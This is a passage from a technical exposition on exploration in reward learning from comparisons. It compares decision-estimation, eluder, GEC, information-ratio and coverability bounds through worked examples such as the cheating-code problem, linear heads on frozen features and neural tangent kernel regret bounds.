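for a numerical constant $C$, where $\Delta$ is slack and the eluder dimension has one function of each pair fixed. They first bound how often a response drawn by posterior sampling exposes a large disagreement between functions that agree closely on average over such draws. The resulting quantity, the disagreement coefficient, is at most four times the eluder dimension. With $\Delta = 1/\gamma$, a linear class in $d$ dimensions has a DEC of at most order $d\log^3\gamma/\gamma$. A direct argument removes the logarithms and gives $d/(4\gamma)$.

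The converse fails here too, because the DEC can be small when the eluder dimension is large. If rewards are concave functions on a region of $d$-dimensional space, the eluder dimension grows exponentially in $d$, while the DEC is at most of order $d^4/\gamma$ up to logarithms. We therefore cannot infer the number of comparisons needed from an exponential eluder dimension without computing the DEC.

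Zhong and colleagues place the GEC between the two kinds of measure. They show that problems with a small Bellman eluder dimension, which for a one-step problem is essentially the eluder dimension of the reward errors, also have a small GEC. Their regret bound, combined with the lower bound, then limits the localized DEC. Suppose some algorithm has regret of at most order $\sqrt{dLT}$, where $L$ is the estimation cost. The lower bound holds for every $\gamma$ and $T$, so we can choose $T$ to be a small multiple of $\gamma^2/(dL)$. The regret is then below $\gamma$, so the lower bound implies that $\mathrm{dec}^{\mathrm{loc}}_\gamma$ is at most of order $dL/\gamma$, up to logarithms.

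That argument works for any regret bound, whichever coefficient it came from. If any algorithm achieves low regret, the localized DEC must be small, so a large localized DEC means that no algorithm can achieve low regret. A large GEC, eluder dimension or information ratio does not imply this, because it may only reflect the strategy behind the measure.

### The cheating code in numbers

Foster and Rakhlin's cheating-code problem illustrates the difference. It has 1,024 ordinary responses and ten poor "cheating" responses that encode the index of the best response in binary. Each cheating response has mean reward $-1$ if its binary digit is 1 and 0 if the digit is 0. To bound the DEC, Foster and Rakhlin let the learner play the response that looks best under its guess with probability $1-\epsilon$, and a random cheating response with probability $\epsilon = 2\log_2(A)/\gamma$.

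With $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the learner cheats in 2% of rounds, which gives each cheating response a probability of 0.2%. The opponent has two options:

- The true model has the same best response as the guess. The learner then loses reward only when it cheats, and at most 2 each time, so its expected regret is at most 0.04.
- The true model has a different best response. Its index then differs from the guessed one in at least one digit, so some cheating response has a reward that is off by 1. The information term is at least $1{,}000 \times 0.002 \times 1 = 2$, which cancels the largest possible regret.

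The value of the game is thus at most 0.04, or $40/\gamma$. Without the cheating responses it would be $1{,}023/(4\gamma)$, or about 0.26. In general the cheating strategy gives a bound of $4\log_2(A)/\gamma$, so doubling the number of ordinary responses adds only $4/\gamma$. (The calculation covers guesses within the class, and a similar strategy gives the same order for mixtures.)

The general regret bound understates this advantage at $A = 1{,}024$. With one function for each possible index and an estimation error of $\ln 1{,}024 \approx 6.9$, it gives about $33\sqrt{T}$, while $\sqrt{AT}$ is $32\sqrt{T}$. The gain appears as $A$ grows. At about a million ordinary responses, the general bound gives $67\sqrt{T}$, while $\sqrt{AT}$ is $1{,}024\sqrt{T}$. Foster and Rakhlin note that a refinement of Estimation-to-Decisions reduces regret to order $\log_2 A$, which does not grow with $T$.

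Learners can differ greatly in regret even with only 1,024 ordinary responses. Suppose that the best ordinary response has reward 0.6, the others have reward 0.5, and observations have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5. A learner that tries each cheating response ten times identifies all ten digits correctly with probability above 99%. It incurs regret of at most 160 during these trials and then plays the best response. An optimistic learner or a posterior sampler never tries a cheating response. Over 100,000 rounds it could try each ordinary response about 98 times, which is too few to detect a difference of 0.1 reliably among so many candidates. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{AT}$, or about 10,000.

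The information ratio of posterior sampling reflects this failure. Under a uniform prior, posterior sampling first plays a random ordinary response. It loses about 0.1 on average and gains only about $0.00002$ nats about the best response, since it almost always tries one of the 1,023 others. The ratio is about 512, essentially the worst case of $A/2$. If the learner plays a cheating response instead, it loses 1.1 on average but gains about 0.34 nats, for a ratio of 3.6. A large ratio for posterior sampling is therefore not evidence that a problem is hard, because another strategy may learn far more per unit of regret.

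The GEC also depends on how the learner collects data. With greedy data collection, it is at least about 2,046 in this problem. This bound comes from cycling repeatedly through the 1,023 hypotheses that each rate a wrong response as the best. Each hypothesis overestimates its own top-rated response by 0.1 but is exactly right about the top-rated responses of the others, so its error on past data grows only once per cycle, when that hypothesis is used. After $k$ cycles, the overestimates add up to $102.3k$ and the sum in brackets is about $5.1k^2$. For large $k$, the inequality therefore holds only if $d$ is at least $102.3^2/5.1$, which before rounding is twice 1,023, or 2,046.

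If the exploration policy plays random cheating responses, the squared error of every wrong hypothesis grows by at least 0.1 per round, and the GEC falls to at most 20. The regret bound then covers the ordinary responses the learner recommends but leaves out the loss from the cheating responses it plays. A learner that kept exploring like this would lose about 1.1 per round, so it has to stop once it has read the digits.

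## A linear reward head on fixed network features

One simple way to build a reward model is to take a trained network, remove its output layer and learn a new one from comparisons. If the rest of the network stays frozen, it turns each prompt and response into a fixed vector $\phi(x,a)$ of $d$ features, and the reward is

$$r(x,a) = \langle\theta,\phi(x,a)\rangle .$$

Only the $d$ numbers in $\theta$ are unknown. However complicated the frozen network is, this reward class is linear, and here all the measures agree. The GEC and the eluder dimension are of order $d$ up to logarithms, the DEC is of order $d/\gamma$, and the information ratio of posterior sampling is at most $d/2$. None of them grows with the number of responses. (These results assume that some $\theta$ reproduces the true reward exactly, which a poor choice of features can rule out.)

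### The elliptical-potential argument for the GEC

Zhong and colleagues bound the GEC of linear problems with a standard tool from linear bandits, the elliptical-potential lemma. The one-step case is short enough to give in full. Let $z_t$ be the feature vector of the response that hypothesis $f^t$ scores highest, and let $w_t$ be the difference between the weights of $f^t$ and the true weights. Suppose that both vectors have length at most 1. The hypothesis then overestimates its favourite response by $\langle w_t,z_t\rangle$, and its squared error on past data is $e_t=\sum_{s<t}\langle w_t,z_s\rangle^2$. Define

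$$V_t = I + \sum_{s<t} z_s z_s^\top, \qquad u_t = z_t^\top V_t^{-1} z_t .$$

The matrix $V_t$ records which directions the learner has already tried, and $u_t$ measures how new the direction $z_t$ is. The proof takes three steps:

1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\langle w_t,z_t\rangle \le \sqrt{w_t^\top V_t w_t}\,\sqrt{u_t}$. The first factor is at most $\sqrt{1+e_t}$, because $w_t^\top V_t w_t = \|w_t\|^2 + e_t$. A hypothesis that fits the past can therefore be badly wrong only in a new direction.
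2. New directions run out. Adding $z_tz_t^\top$ to $V_t$ multiplies its determinant by $1+u_t$, so $\sum_t\ln(1+u_t)=\ln\det V_{T+1}$. The eigenvalues of $V_{T+1}$ add up to at most $d+T$, so its determinant is at most $(1+T/d)^d$. Since $u_t\le 1$ implies $u_t\le 2\ln(1+u_t)$, the total novelty $\sum_t u_t$ is at most $D = 2d\ln(1+T/d)$.
3. A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz, this time over rounds, gives

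$$\sum_{t=1}^T\langle w_t,z_t\rangle \le \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t(1+e_t)}\,\sqrt{D} \le \Big[D\sum_{t=1}^T e_t\Big]^{1/2}+\sqrt{DT}.$$

This is the GEC inequality with coefficient $D$, since the last term is at most the allowed burn-in term $2\sqrt{DT}$. The GEC is therefore at most $2d\ln(1+T/d)$.

The logarithm comes from repeating a direction. If the learner plays the same unit vector in every round, the novelty is $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on, which adds up to about $\ln T$. With $d$ perpendicular directions, the learner can go through this series $d$ times. When the feedback compares two responses, $z_t$ is the difference between their feature vectors, rescaled if necessary, and the errors are in the reward gap.

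Step 2 uses the dimension only to bound a determinant. Zhong and colleagues bound the GEC by twice the *information gain*, the largest value that $\ln\det V_{T+1}$ can take. Their result holds in any Hilbert space, including infinite-dimensional ones, so it also covers very wide networks.

### Optimal design and the DEC

Inverse gap weighting explores every response separately, which is wasteful when a few responses reveal the reward of all the others. A linear learner should explore mainly responses whose features cover the space well. A theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz from 1960 guarantees that such a set exists. For any compact set of feature vectors that spans $d$ dimensions, there is a distribution $q$ over responses, called a G-optimal design, with

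$$\phi(a)^\top\Sigma_q^{-1}\phi(a)\le d \ \text{ for every } a,\qquad \Sigma_q = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\big[\phi(a)\phi(a)^\top\big].$$

If the features include $d$ perpendicular unit vectors and no vector is longer than 1, the uniform distribution over the $d$ corresponding responses has this property. In general, the design needs at most $d(d+1)/2$ responses, however many are available.

Foster and Rakhlin combine the design with inverse gap weighting. Let $\hat f$ be the learner's guess, $\hat a$ its best response and $g(a)=\hat f(\hat a)-\hat f(a)$ the estimated gap. The learner divides each $\phi(a)$ by $\sqrt{1+\gamma g(a)/d}$, so that responses that look poor count for less, and computes a G-optimal design $\bar q$ for the shortened vectors. It then puts half the weight on $\hat a$ and half on the design to get $q$, and plays

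$$p(a) = \frac{q(a)}{\lambda+\gamma g(a)/d},$$

where $\lambda$, which lies between $1/2$ and 1, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this works in the squared-error game, let $f$ be the true reward and $a^\star$ its best response. The expected regret splits exactly into four parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[g(a)] + \mathbb{E}_p\big[\hat f(a)-f(a)\big] + \big[f(a^\star)-\hat f(a^\star)\big] - g(a^\star).$$

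The first part is the reward lost by playing responses that look poor, and the weighting keeps it at or below $d/(2\gamma)$. The second is at most $1/(2\gamma)$ plus half of the information term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_p[(f(a)-\hat f(a))^2]$. The third is the error in the estimated reward of a response that the learner may never have played. By Cauchy–Schwarz and the property of the design, it is at most $d/\gamma + g(a^\star)$ plus the other half of the information term. The fourth part cancels $g(a^\star)$, so the value of the game is at most $(3d+1)/(2\gamma)$.

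If $d$ responses have linearly independent features, a suitable $\theta$ can give them any rewards, so the game is the same as for $d$ unrelated responses. This gives a matching lower bound of $(d-1)/(4\gamma)$, provided $\gamma$ is large enough that limits on the size of $\theta$ do not matter. The explicit strategy is therefore within a factor of about six of the optimum. The posterior-sampling argument does not construct a strategy, but its bound of $d/(4\gamma)$ is almost exact.

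With preference feedback, the learner can draw a response from $p$ and compare it with $\hat a$, using differences from $\phi(\hat a)$ as features. The sigmoid shrinks an error in the reward gap by a factor of at most $\kappa$. For guesses within the class, the coefficient therefore grows by a factor of at most order $\kappa^2$, and its dependence on $d$ stays the same. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\kappa^2$ is about 26.

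### The information ratio of posterior sampling

Russo and Van Roy prove that posterior sampling has an information ratio of at most $d/2$ for linear rewards observed in $[0,1]$, where the general bound is $A/2$. Their proof arranges the learner's possible surprises in a square matrix. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that $a$ is the best response, and define

$$M_{ab} = \sqrt{p(a)p(b)}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_t[r^\star(a)\mid a^\star=b]-\mathbb{E}_t[r^\star(a)]\Big).$$

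The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ measures how much the learner would revise its estimate of $a$'s reward if it learned that $b$ was best. The diagonal entries sum to the expected regret, and by Pinsker's inequality the sum of all squared entries is at most half the information gain. For linear rewards, each entry is an inner product of two $d$-dimensional vectors, one depending only on $a$ and the other only on $b$, so the matrix has rank at most $d$. The squared trace of a matrix is at most its rank times the sum of its squared entries, so the squared expected regret is at most $d/2$ times the information gain.

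This proof gives the $d/2$ bound for reward feedback, but the bound does not automatically carry over to comparisons. The expected outcome of a comparison is a sigmoid of a linear function, and averaging it over the posterior gives a matrix that need not have rank $d$.

### What the bounds promise for 4,096 features

For a frozen language model whose last hidden layer has $d=4{,}096$ units, the bound on the GEC after a million rounds is $2\times4{,}096\times\ln(1+244)$, or about 45,000. The regret bound for an optimistic learner is of order $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{GEC}}\,\beta T}$, where $\beta$ is the width of the confidence set. Even with $\beta$ as low as $d$, this is about 14 million. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed one million after a million rounds, and the bound is vacuous. It drops below the number of rounds only after about 380 million rounds, and it guarantees an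 average regret of 0.1 per round only after about 55 billion.

The Bayesian bound is much better when there are few candidates. With one prompt and 1,000 candidate responses, the entropy of the best response is at most $\ln 1{,}000\approx 6.9$. The expected regret of posterior sampling is then at most $\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot4{,}096\cdot6.9\cdot T}$, so the expected average regret is at most 0.1 after about 1.4 million rounds of reward feedback.

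How loose these figures are depends on the response set. Foster and colleagues note that the true rate is $d\sqrt T$ if the feature vectors fill the whole unit ball. In that case, reaching a loss of 0.1 does take about $d^2/0.1^2$, or 1.7 billion, rounds.

The GEC bound of 45,000 assumes that the learner's feature vectors spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. The bound is likely to be smaller for real features, because their variation tends to concentrate in a few directions. If the $i$-th largest eigenvalue of their average outer product is proportional to $1/i^2$, then $2\ln\det V_{T+1}$ is only about 4,600 after a million rounds. A theorem stated in terms of $d$ does not reflect this tenfold reduction.

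### Very wide networks near their initialization

A network with enough neurons in each layer can fit its training data while its weights barely move from their random starting values $\theta_0$. In this regime the network is nearly linear in its weights:

$$f(\theta;x) \approx f(\theta_0;x) + \langle\nabla f(\theta_0;x),\,\theta-\theta_0\rangle .$$

The gradient $\nabla f(\theta_0;x)$ serves as a fixed feature vector with one entry per weight. Inner products of these gradients form the *neural tangent kernel*, and $H$ denotes the matrix of its values on all $TA$ feature vectors offered over $T$ rounds with $A$ responses each. The number of weights far exceeds $T$, so a bound in terms of $d$ is useless. Two algorithms for wide networks, NeuralUCB (based on optimism) and NeuralTS (based on posterior sampling), come with regret bounds of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, where

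$$\tilde d = \frac{\ln\det(I+H/\lambda)}{\ln(1+TA/\lambda)}$$

is the *effective dimension* and $\lambda$ is a regularization parameter. The numerator is the log-determinant from the elliptical-potential argument, taken over every response offered instead of only those played. The bounds also contain a term for the size of the weight change needed to reproduce the true rewards, much as the linear argument limits the length of $w_t$.

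Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, examine how large $\tilde d$ can get. Both guarantees assume that the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ is at least some $\lambda_0>0$. Each of the $TA$ factors in the determinant is then at least $1+\lambda_0/\lambda$, so

$$\tilde d \ge TA\,\frac{\ln(1+\lambda_0/\lambda)}{\ln(1+TA/\lambda)} .$$

If $\lambda_0$ stays constant, the effective dimension grows in proportion to $T$ up to a logarithm, and the regret bound grows like $T^{3/2}$, faster than the worst possible regret. This derivation is sound. (A companion theorem relies on a reward vector at 45 degrees to every eigenvector of $H$, which cannot exist in more than two dimensions, but the eigenvalue argument does not need it.)

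The assumption of a constant $\lambda_0$ must eventually fail if the inputs have a fixed dimension, because as more inputs are added, some will lie close together, and two nearly identical inputs push the smallest eigenvalue towards zero. But a sphere in thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of well-separated points, so the assumption may hold for far longer than any realistic experiment runs.

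Deb and colleagues also report, citing earlier work, that $\tilde d$ grows only logarithmically with $T$ when the kernel's eigenvalues fall polynomially. That seems too generous. If all feature vectors have length 1, the eigenvalues of $H$ add up to $n=TA$. With the $i$-th eigenvalue proportional to $1/i^2$ and $\lambda=1$, the log-determinant is about $\sqrt{6n}$, so $\tilde d$ grows almost as fast as $\sqrt n$. Exponential decay does give logarithmic growth. The difference is large even for 10,000 rounds with ten responses each, where regret cannot exceed 10,000:

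| Eigenvalues of $H$ | Effective dimension | Main term of the NeuralUCB bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fall exponentially, as $e^{-i}$ | about 6 | 6,800 |
| Fall as $1/i^2$ | about 67 | 77,000 |
| Never fall below 0.1 | at least 828 | at least 953,000 |

Only the first row gives a guarantee, and that guarantee is weak. With polynomial decay, the bound grows more slowly than $T$ only if the eigenvalues fall faster than $1/i^2$.

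Deb and colleagues prove a result about the size of the published regret bounds for NeuralUCB and NeuralTS, but they describe it as linear regret for the algorithms themselves. A vacuous bound does not show that an algorithm fails. They also propose a regression-based algorithm and claim that its regret is of order $\sqrt{AT}$ up to logarithmic factors and does not depend on the effective dimension.

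That claim cannot hold in the generality stated. Suppose each round offers two responses whose feature vectors are perpendicular to all earlier ones, and a coin flip decides which has reward 1 and which has reward 0. A wide enough network can represent any such assignment, so the theorem's assumptions hold. But earlier rounds give no information about the next one, so every learner loses $1/2$ per round on average. The effective dimension in this example is proportional to $T$ up to a logarithm, which correctly reflects that regret grows linearly.

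The proof has a gap. It concludes that the total squared prediction error over $T$ rounds is of order $\log T$ because a wide network can fit all the outcomes perfectly, but the network fits them afterwards, while the learner has to predict each one in advance. If outcomes are fair coin flips, the expected squared error is at least $1/4$ per round, or 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. The proof also needs the training loss to curve upwards in every direction of weight space, and it adds random perturbations to the network's output to achieve this. For a network of width one million, it uses about 110 perturbations, which can supply curvature in at most that many directions, but the network has more than a million weights.

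In experiments on six classification data sets, Deb and colleagues' algorithms performed more consistently than NeuralUCB and NeuralTS. The experiments used networks with 100 hidden neurons and left out the perturbation, so they support the algorithms but not the theorem.

### Where linearity ends

All of these proofs require fixed features. If the learner trains the feature weights $v$ along with the head, two hypotheses differ by $\langle\theta,\phi_v(x,a)\rangle-\langle\theta',\phi_{v'}(x,a)\rangle$, which is no longer an inner product with a single known vector. The elliptical-potential argument then has no common matrix $V_t$ for recording past directions, the optimal design has no fixed feature vectors to cover, and the matrix in the information-ratio proof can have rank far above $d$. Adding the number of trainable weights to $d$ does not solve the problem, because a head on a single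 trainable ReLU feature already has exponential eluder dimension.

Extreme width avoids the problem only by keeping the features nearly fixed. Deb and colleagues' analysis assumes a width on the order of $T^5L/\lambda_0^6$ for a network with $L$ hidden layers. Even if we ignore constants and set $L=\lambda_0=1$, $T = 1{,}000$ rounds would require $10^{15}$ neurons per layer. At ordinary widths, training can change the features substantially, and then neither $d$ nor the effective dimension at initialization bounds how much exploration is needed.

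## Any reward network with a few candidate responses per prompt

Once training changes a network's features, the number of candidate responses can still limit how much a learner has to explore, but the feature dimension no longer does. Suppose the learner chooses among $A$ candidates for each prompt, for example eight answers from a language model. The DEC is then at most $(A-1)/(4\gamma)$ for every reward class, from a single neuron to a transformer, and the information ratio of posterior sampling is at most $A/2$. The GEC is of order $A$, up to a logarithm, when prompts come from a fixed distribution, but it can be very large even with two responses when prompts come in arbitrary order.

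### Why the architecture drops out

On a fixed prompt $x$, any reward network gives a list of $A$ numbers, one per response. In the DEC game, the opponent picks the true rewards from the lists that the class can produce. Letting the opponent pick any list cannot lower the value of the game, so the exact value for unrestricted rewards is an upper bound for every class of reward networks.

Foster and Rakhlin show that the learner can solve the game separately for each prompt as it arrives. The regret bound for Estimation-to-Decisions then holds with the game's largest value on any single prompt, even if an adversary who has seen the whole history chooses the prompts.

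Let $\hat f$ be the learner's guess on the prompt and $g(a)$ the estimated gap between the top-ranked response and $a$, so that inverse gap weighting plays $a$ with probability $p(a)=1/(\lambda+4\gamma g(a))$. The proof that this rule solves the game has three steps:

1. Fix $p$ and the response $a^\star$ that the opponent wants to make best. The opponent's payoff is quadratic in the errors of the guess. To maximize it, the opponent sets every reward $1/(2\gamma)$ below the guess and then raises the reward of $a^\star$ by $1/(2\gamma p(a^\star))$. The payoff becomes
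$$\hat f(a^\star)-\mathbb{E}_p[\hat f(a)]+\frac{1}{4\gamma p(a^\star)}-\frac{1}{4\gamma}.$$
2. Under inverse gap weighting, $1/(4\gamma p(a^\star))=\lambda/(4\gamma)+g(a^\star)$. The opponent gains by picking a response that the learner rarely plays, but loses exactly as much because that response looks poor. The payoff is $\mathbb{E}_p[g(a)]+(\lambda-1)/(4\gamma)$ for every choice of $a^\star$.
3. The rule also gives $p(a)g(a)=(1-\lambda p(a))/(4\gamma)$. Summing over responses yields $\mathbb{E}_p[g(a)]=(A-\lambda)/(4\gamma)$, so the payoff is $(A-1)/(4\gamma)$.

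No other distribution does better, because for every $p$, if we average the payoff in step 1 over $a^\star$ drawn from $p$, the two terms in $\hat f$ cancel and $(A-1)/(4\gamma)$ remains.

In the earlier example with guesses of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 and $\gamma=50$, suppose the opponent makes the second response best. It does best by setting the true rewards to about 0.79, 0.90 and 0.29. The learner loses 0.11 in expectation, but subtracting 0.10 for the evidence against its guess leaves the opponent with 0.01.

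With $\gamma$ tuned to the horizon, regret is at most $\sqrt{(A-1)\,T\,\mathrm{Est}}$, where $\mathrm{Est}$ bounds the total squared estimation error. For eight responses, a million rounds and $\mathrm{Est}=100$, this is about 26,500. Foster and Rakhlin also analyse the simpler $\varepsilon$-greedy rule, which plays a uniformly random response with a fixed probability and the top-ranked one otherwise. Its bound grows like $T^{2/3}$ and, with the best $\varepsilon$, is about 221,000 in the same example. This bound is larger because $\varepsilon$-greedy explores responses that already look hopeless as often as close competitors.

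### Posterior sampling and the decoupling coefficient

Posterior sampling achieves almost the same bound without any weighting rule. The proof rests on one inequality. Draw a reward function $f$ from any distribution $q$, let $a_f$ be its best response, and let $p$ be the resulting distribution of $a_f$. For any fixed function $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim q}\big[f(a_f)-h(a_f)\big]\le\sqrt{A\;\mathbb{E}_{f\sim q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[(f(a)-h(a))^2\big]} .$$

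The response depends on the function in the left-hand side but is independent of it in the right-hand side. The proof is the Cauchy–Schwarz argument that bounds the information ratio of posterior sampling, with any $h$ in place of the mean reward.

If $h$ is the mean of $f$ under a prior, the left side is the expected regret of posterior sampling. The inequality then leads to the bounds already given for $A$ responses, which are $A/(4\gamma)$ for the DEC and $A/2$ for the information ratio. The information ratio does not grow when prompts vary, because an observation gives at least as much information about the best responses to all prompts as about the best response to the current one.

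Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, uses the inequality to bound regret for every true reward function instead of on average over a prior. He takes $h$ to be the true reward $r^\star$ and defines the *decoupling coefficient* as the smallest constant that can replace $A$ for every distribution $q$. By the inequality above it is at most $A$ for any network. If $f_t$ is the sampled function and $a_t$ its best response, the regret in a round splits into

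$$\big[f_t(a_t)-r^\star(a_t)\big]-\big[f_t(a_t)-r^\star(a^\star)\big].$$

The decoupling coefficient controls the first bracket. The second bracket reduces regret if $f_t$ predicts a higher reward than the best response actually earns, but ordinary posterior sampling does not ensure this.

Zhang gives an example with two responses and $N$ functions. All the functions assign reward 0.5 to response 1. The true function assigns reward 1 to response 2, and the others assign it at most 0.4. Under a uniform prior, the learner plays response 1 until it draws the true function, and it learns nothing from doing so. Its regret is at least $0.5\,T(1-1/N)^T$, or about 184,000 for $N=T=10^6$. This is consistent with the bound on the information ratio, which averages over the prior, because the prior gives this true function a probability of one in a million.

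Zhang's remedy, Feel-Good Thompson sampling, multiplies the posterior weight of each function by $\exp(\lambda\max_a f(x_s,a))$ for every past prompt $x_s$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus and the maximum is capped. In the example, the true function's weight grows by a factor of $e^{\lambda/2}$ per round relative to the weight of each of the other functions. With $\lambda=1/\sqrt T$, it matches their combined weight after about $2\sqrt T\ln N\approx 27{,}600$ rounds, by which time the regret is about 13,800. For a finite class of $N$ functions, Zhang obtains regret of order $\sqrt{AT\ln N}$, which matches the known lower bound.

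The decoupling coefficient can be small even with many responses. *Variance-Aware Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) generalizes the coefficient and shows that it is of order $d$, up to logarithms, for linear rewards. For other classes, the paper's bound depends on a generalized eluder dimension, so it is of little use for ReLU networks when there are many responses.

### How optimism fails with two responses

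Optimism has no comparable guarantee. Foster and Rakhlin present a class with $N$ prompts, two responses and $N+1$ reward functions. Under the true function, response 1 is better on every prompt. Each alternative $f_i$ differs from it on a single prompt $x_i$:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True function, every prompt | 1/2 | 0 |
| $f_i$ on prompt $x_i$ | 0 | 1 |
| $f_i$ on all other prompts | 1/2 | 0 |

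Suppose rewards have no noise and the prompts arrive in order. When $x_i$ appears, $f_i$ fits everything the learner has seen, so the highest reward still possible is 1 for response 2 and 1/2 for response 1. The optimistic learner plays response 2, loses 1/2, rules out $f_i$ and makes the same mistake on the next prompt. Its total regret is $N/2$, although the estimation term is only $\ln(N+1)$.

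A very small network can represent this class. Let the prompts be unit vectors at least 60 degrees apart, and let one ReLU neuron compute $u(x)=\max\{2\langle\theta,x\rangle-1,0\}$. Give response 2 the reward $u(x)$ and response 1 the reward $\tfrac12-\tfrac12u(x)$. Then $\theta=0$ gives the true function and $\theta=x_i$ gives $f_i$. In 24 dimensions, 196,560 such prompts fit, so an optimistic learner using a network with only 24 trainable weights can incur a regret of 98,280 over 196,560 rounds.

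Inverse gap weighting avoids the trap because it acts on a combined prediction from all plausible functions. No single $f_i$ has much weight, so the predicted rewards stay close to 1/2 and 0. With an estimation error of $\ln 196{,}561\approx12.2$, its regret is at most about 1,550. In this example, it would play response 2 in about 0.8% of rounds, and its regret would be roughly 770. Feel-Good Thompson sampling also avoids the trap because its bonus favors functions that predict high rewards on past prompts, and $f_i$ gets no bonus before $x_i$ has appeared.

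Like optimism, the GEC does badly when prompts can arrive in any order. In round $i$, take hypothesis $f_i$ and prompt $x_i$. Each $f_i$ overestimates its preferred response by 1 but fits all earlier data perfectly. Over $N$ rounds the GEC inequality becomes $N\le2\sqrt{dN}+\epsilon N$, so $d$ must be at least about $N/4$. In the 24-weight example this lower bound is about 49,000, while the DEC is at most $1/(4\gamma)$.

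A learner that is optimistic about each prompt separately still does badly when prompts are random. If the 196,560 prompts are equally likely, about 63% of them appear at least once in 196,560 rounds. The learner loses 1/2 the first time each prompt appears, or about 62,000 in total.

### Coverability when prompts come from a fixed distribution

A learner can instead be optimistic about the average reward over all prompts. It picks the hypothesis with the highest predicted average and follows it on whatever prompt arrives. In the two-response example, each $f_i$ predicts an average only $1/(2N)$ above the truth, and following it leads to a mistake only if the prompt is $x_i$. The expected loss over $N$ rounds is at most 1/2, compared with about 62,000 from being optimistic about each prompt separately.

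Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general guarantee for this kind of optimism. Their measure is *coverability*. For a single choice per prompt, let $d^\pi(x,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ meets prompt $x$ and plays response $a$. Coverability is

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\inf_{\mu}\ \sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \max_{x,a}\frac{d^\pi(x,a)}{\mu(x,a)},$$

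where $\mu$ ranges over probability distributions on prompt-response pairs and $\Pi$ contains the best policy under each hypothesis. A value of 8 means that some fixed distribution, multiplied by 8, dominates every policy in $\Pi$. The learner does not have to know this distribution.

If prompts have a fixed distribution $\rho$ and each has $A$ candidate responses, then $d^\pi(x,a)\le\rho(x)$, so choosing $\mu(x,a)=\rho(x)/A$ gives $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\le A$ for every reward class. If policies always play the top-ranked response, only responses that some network in the class ranks first need coverage. $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ then equals the average number of such responses per prompt, which can be smaller than $A$.

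Xie and colleagues bound the regret of an optimistic algorithm called GOLF by order $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,T\log(T|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)\log T}$ for problems with a fixed number of steps. Their main assumption, Bellman completeness, essentially reduces here to requiring that the class contain the true reward function. The bound is stated in terms of coverability, but the paper also introduces a broader measure, the *sequential extrapolation coefficient*, to unify coverability with older coefficients. This measure differs from the GEC, though both compare a hypothesis's current errors with its errors on past data.

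A direct argument also bounds the GEC if values and errors are averages over prompts. Let $d_t$ be the distribution of prompt-response pairs in round $t$, let $n_t=\sum_{s<t}d_s$ be the expected number of earlier visits to each pair, and let $e_t$ be the hypothesis's expected squared error on past data. Rewards lie in $[0,1]$.

1. Treat a pair $(x,a)$ as new until $n_t(x,a)$ reaches $\rho(x)$. Each pair receives less than $2\rho(x)$ visits in expectation while it is new, so errors on new pairs add up to at most $2A$.
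2. On the remaining pairs, Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the average overestimate in round $t$ by $\sqrt{e_t}$ times the square root of $\sum d_t^2/n_t$.
3. Since $d_t\le\rho(x)$, each term is at most $\rho(x)\,d_t/n_t$. The ratios $d_t/n_t$ for one pair sum to at most $2\ln T$, by the same logarithmic argument as for repeated directions in the linear case. The total over all pairs and rounds is at most $2A\ln T$.

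By Cauchy–Schwarz over rounds, the overestimates sum to at most $[2A\ln T\sum_te_t]^{1/2}+2A$. The GEC is therefore at most $2A\ln T$ once $T$ exceeds $A$. For eight responses and a million rounds, this bound is about 221 for any network, whereas the corresponding bound for a linear head on 4,096 features was about 45,000.

The eluder dimension does not reflect this simplification because it does not account for how often each prompt occurs. Xie and colleagues show that the Bellman-eluder dimension, which extends it to multi-step problems, does not optimally capture coverability either. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also states its bounds in terms of coverability, and notes that eluder-type measures for learning from human feedback can be too pessimistic.

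### Bounds for pairwise comparisons

With comparisons, the learner chooses one of $A^2$ ordered pairs of responses. Naively applying inverse gap weighting to pairs would give a bound of order $A^2/\gamma$. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, reduce this to $5A/\gamma$ for $\gamma\ge2A$.

They describe preferences by a matrix whose entry $P[a,b]$ is the probability that $a$ beats $b$ minus the probability that $b$ beats $a$. The matrix need not come from a reward function, so preferences may run in a circle. The learner estimates it by regression, giving $\widehat Y$, and finds a distribution $p$ that satisfies

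$$\sum_b\widehat Y[a,b]\,p(b)+\frac{2}{\gamma\,p(a)}\le\frac{5A}{\gamma}\quad\text{for every response }a .$$

It then draws both responses independently from $p$. The first term keeps any response from beating the learner's choices by much, and the second keeps every probability away from zero.

Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that such a distribution exists by letting the opponent move first. If the opponent announces a distribution $q$ over rival responses, the learner can copy $q$ and mix in a little uniform play. Because $P[a,b]=-P[b,a]$, a distribution is even against itself, so the main term vanishes. The uniform play adds at most $A/\gamma$, and the second term is at most $4A/\gamma$. Finding $p$ is a convex problem in $A$ variables, which is easy to solve for eight responses.

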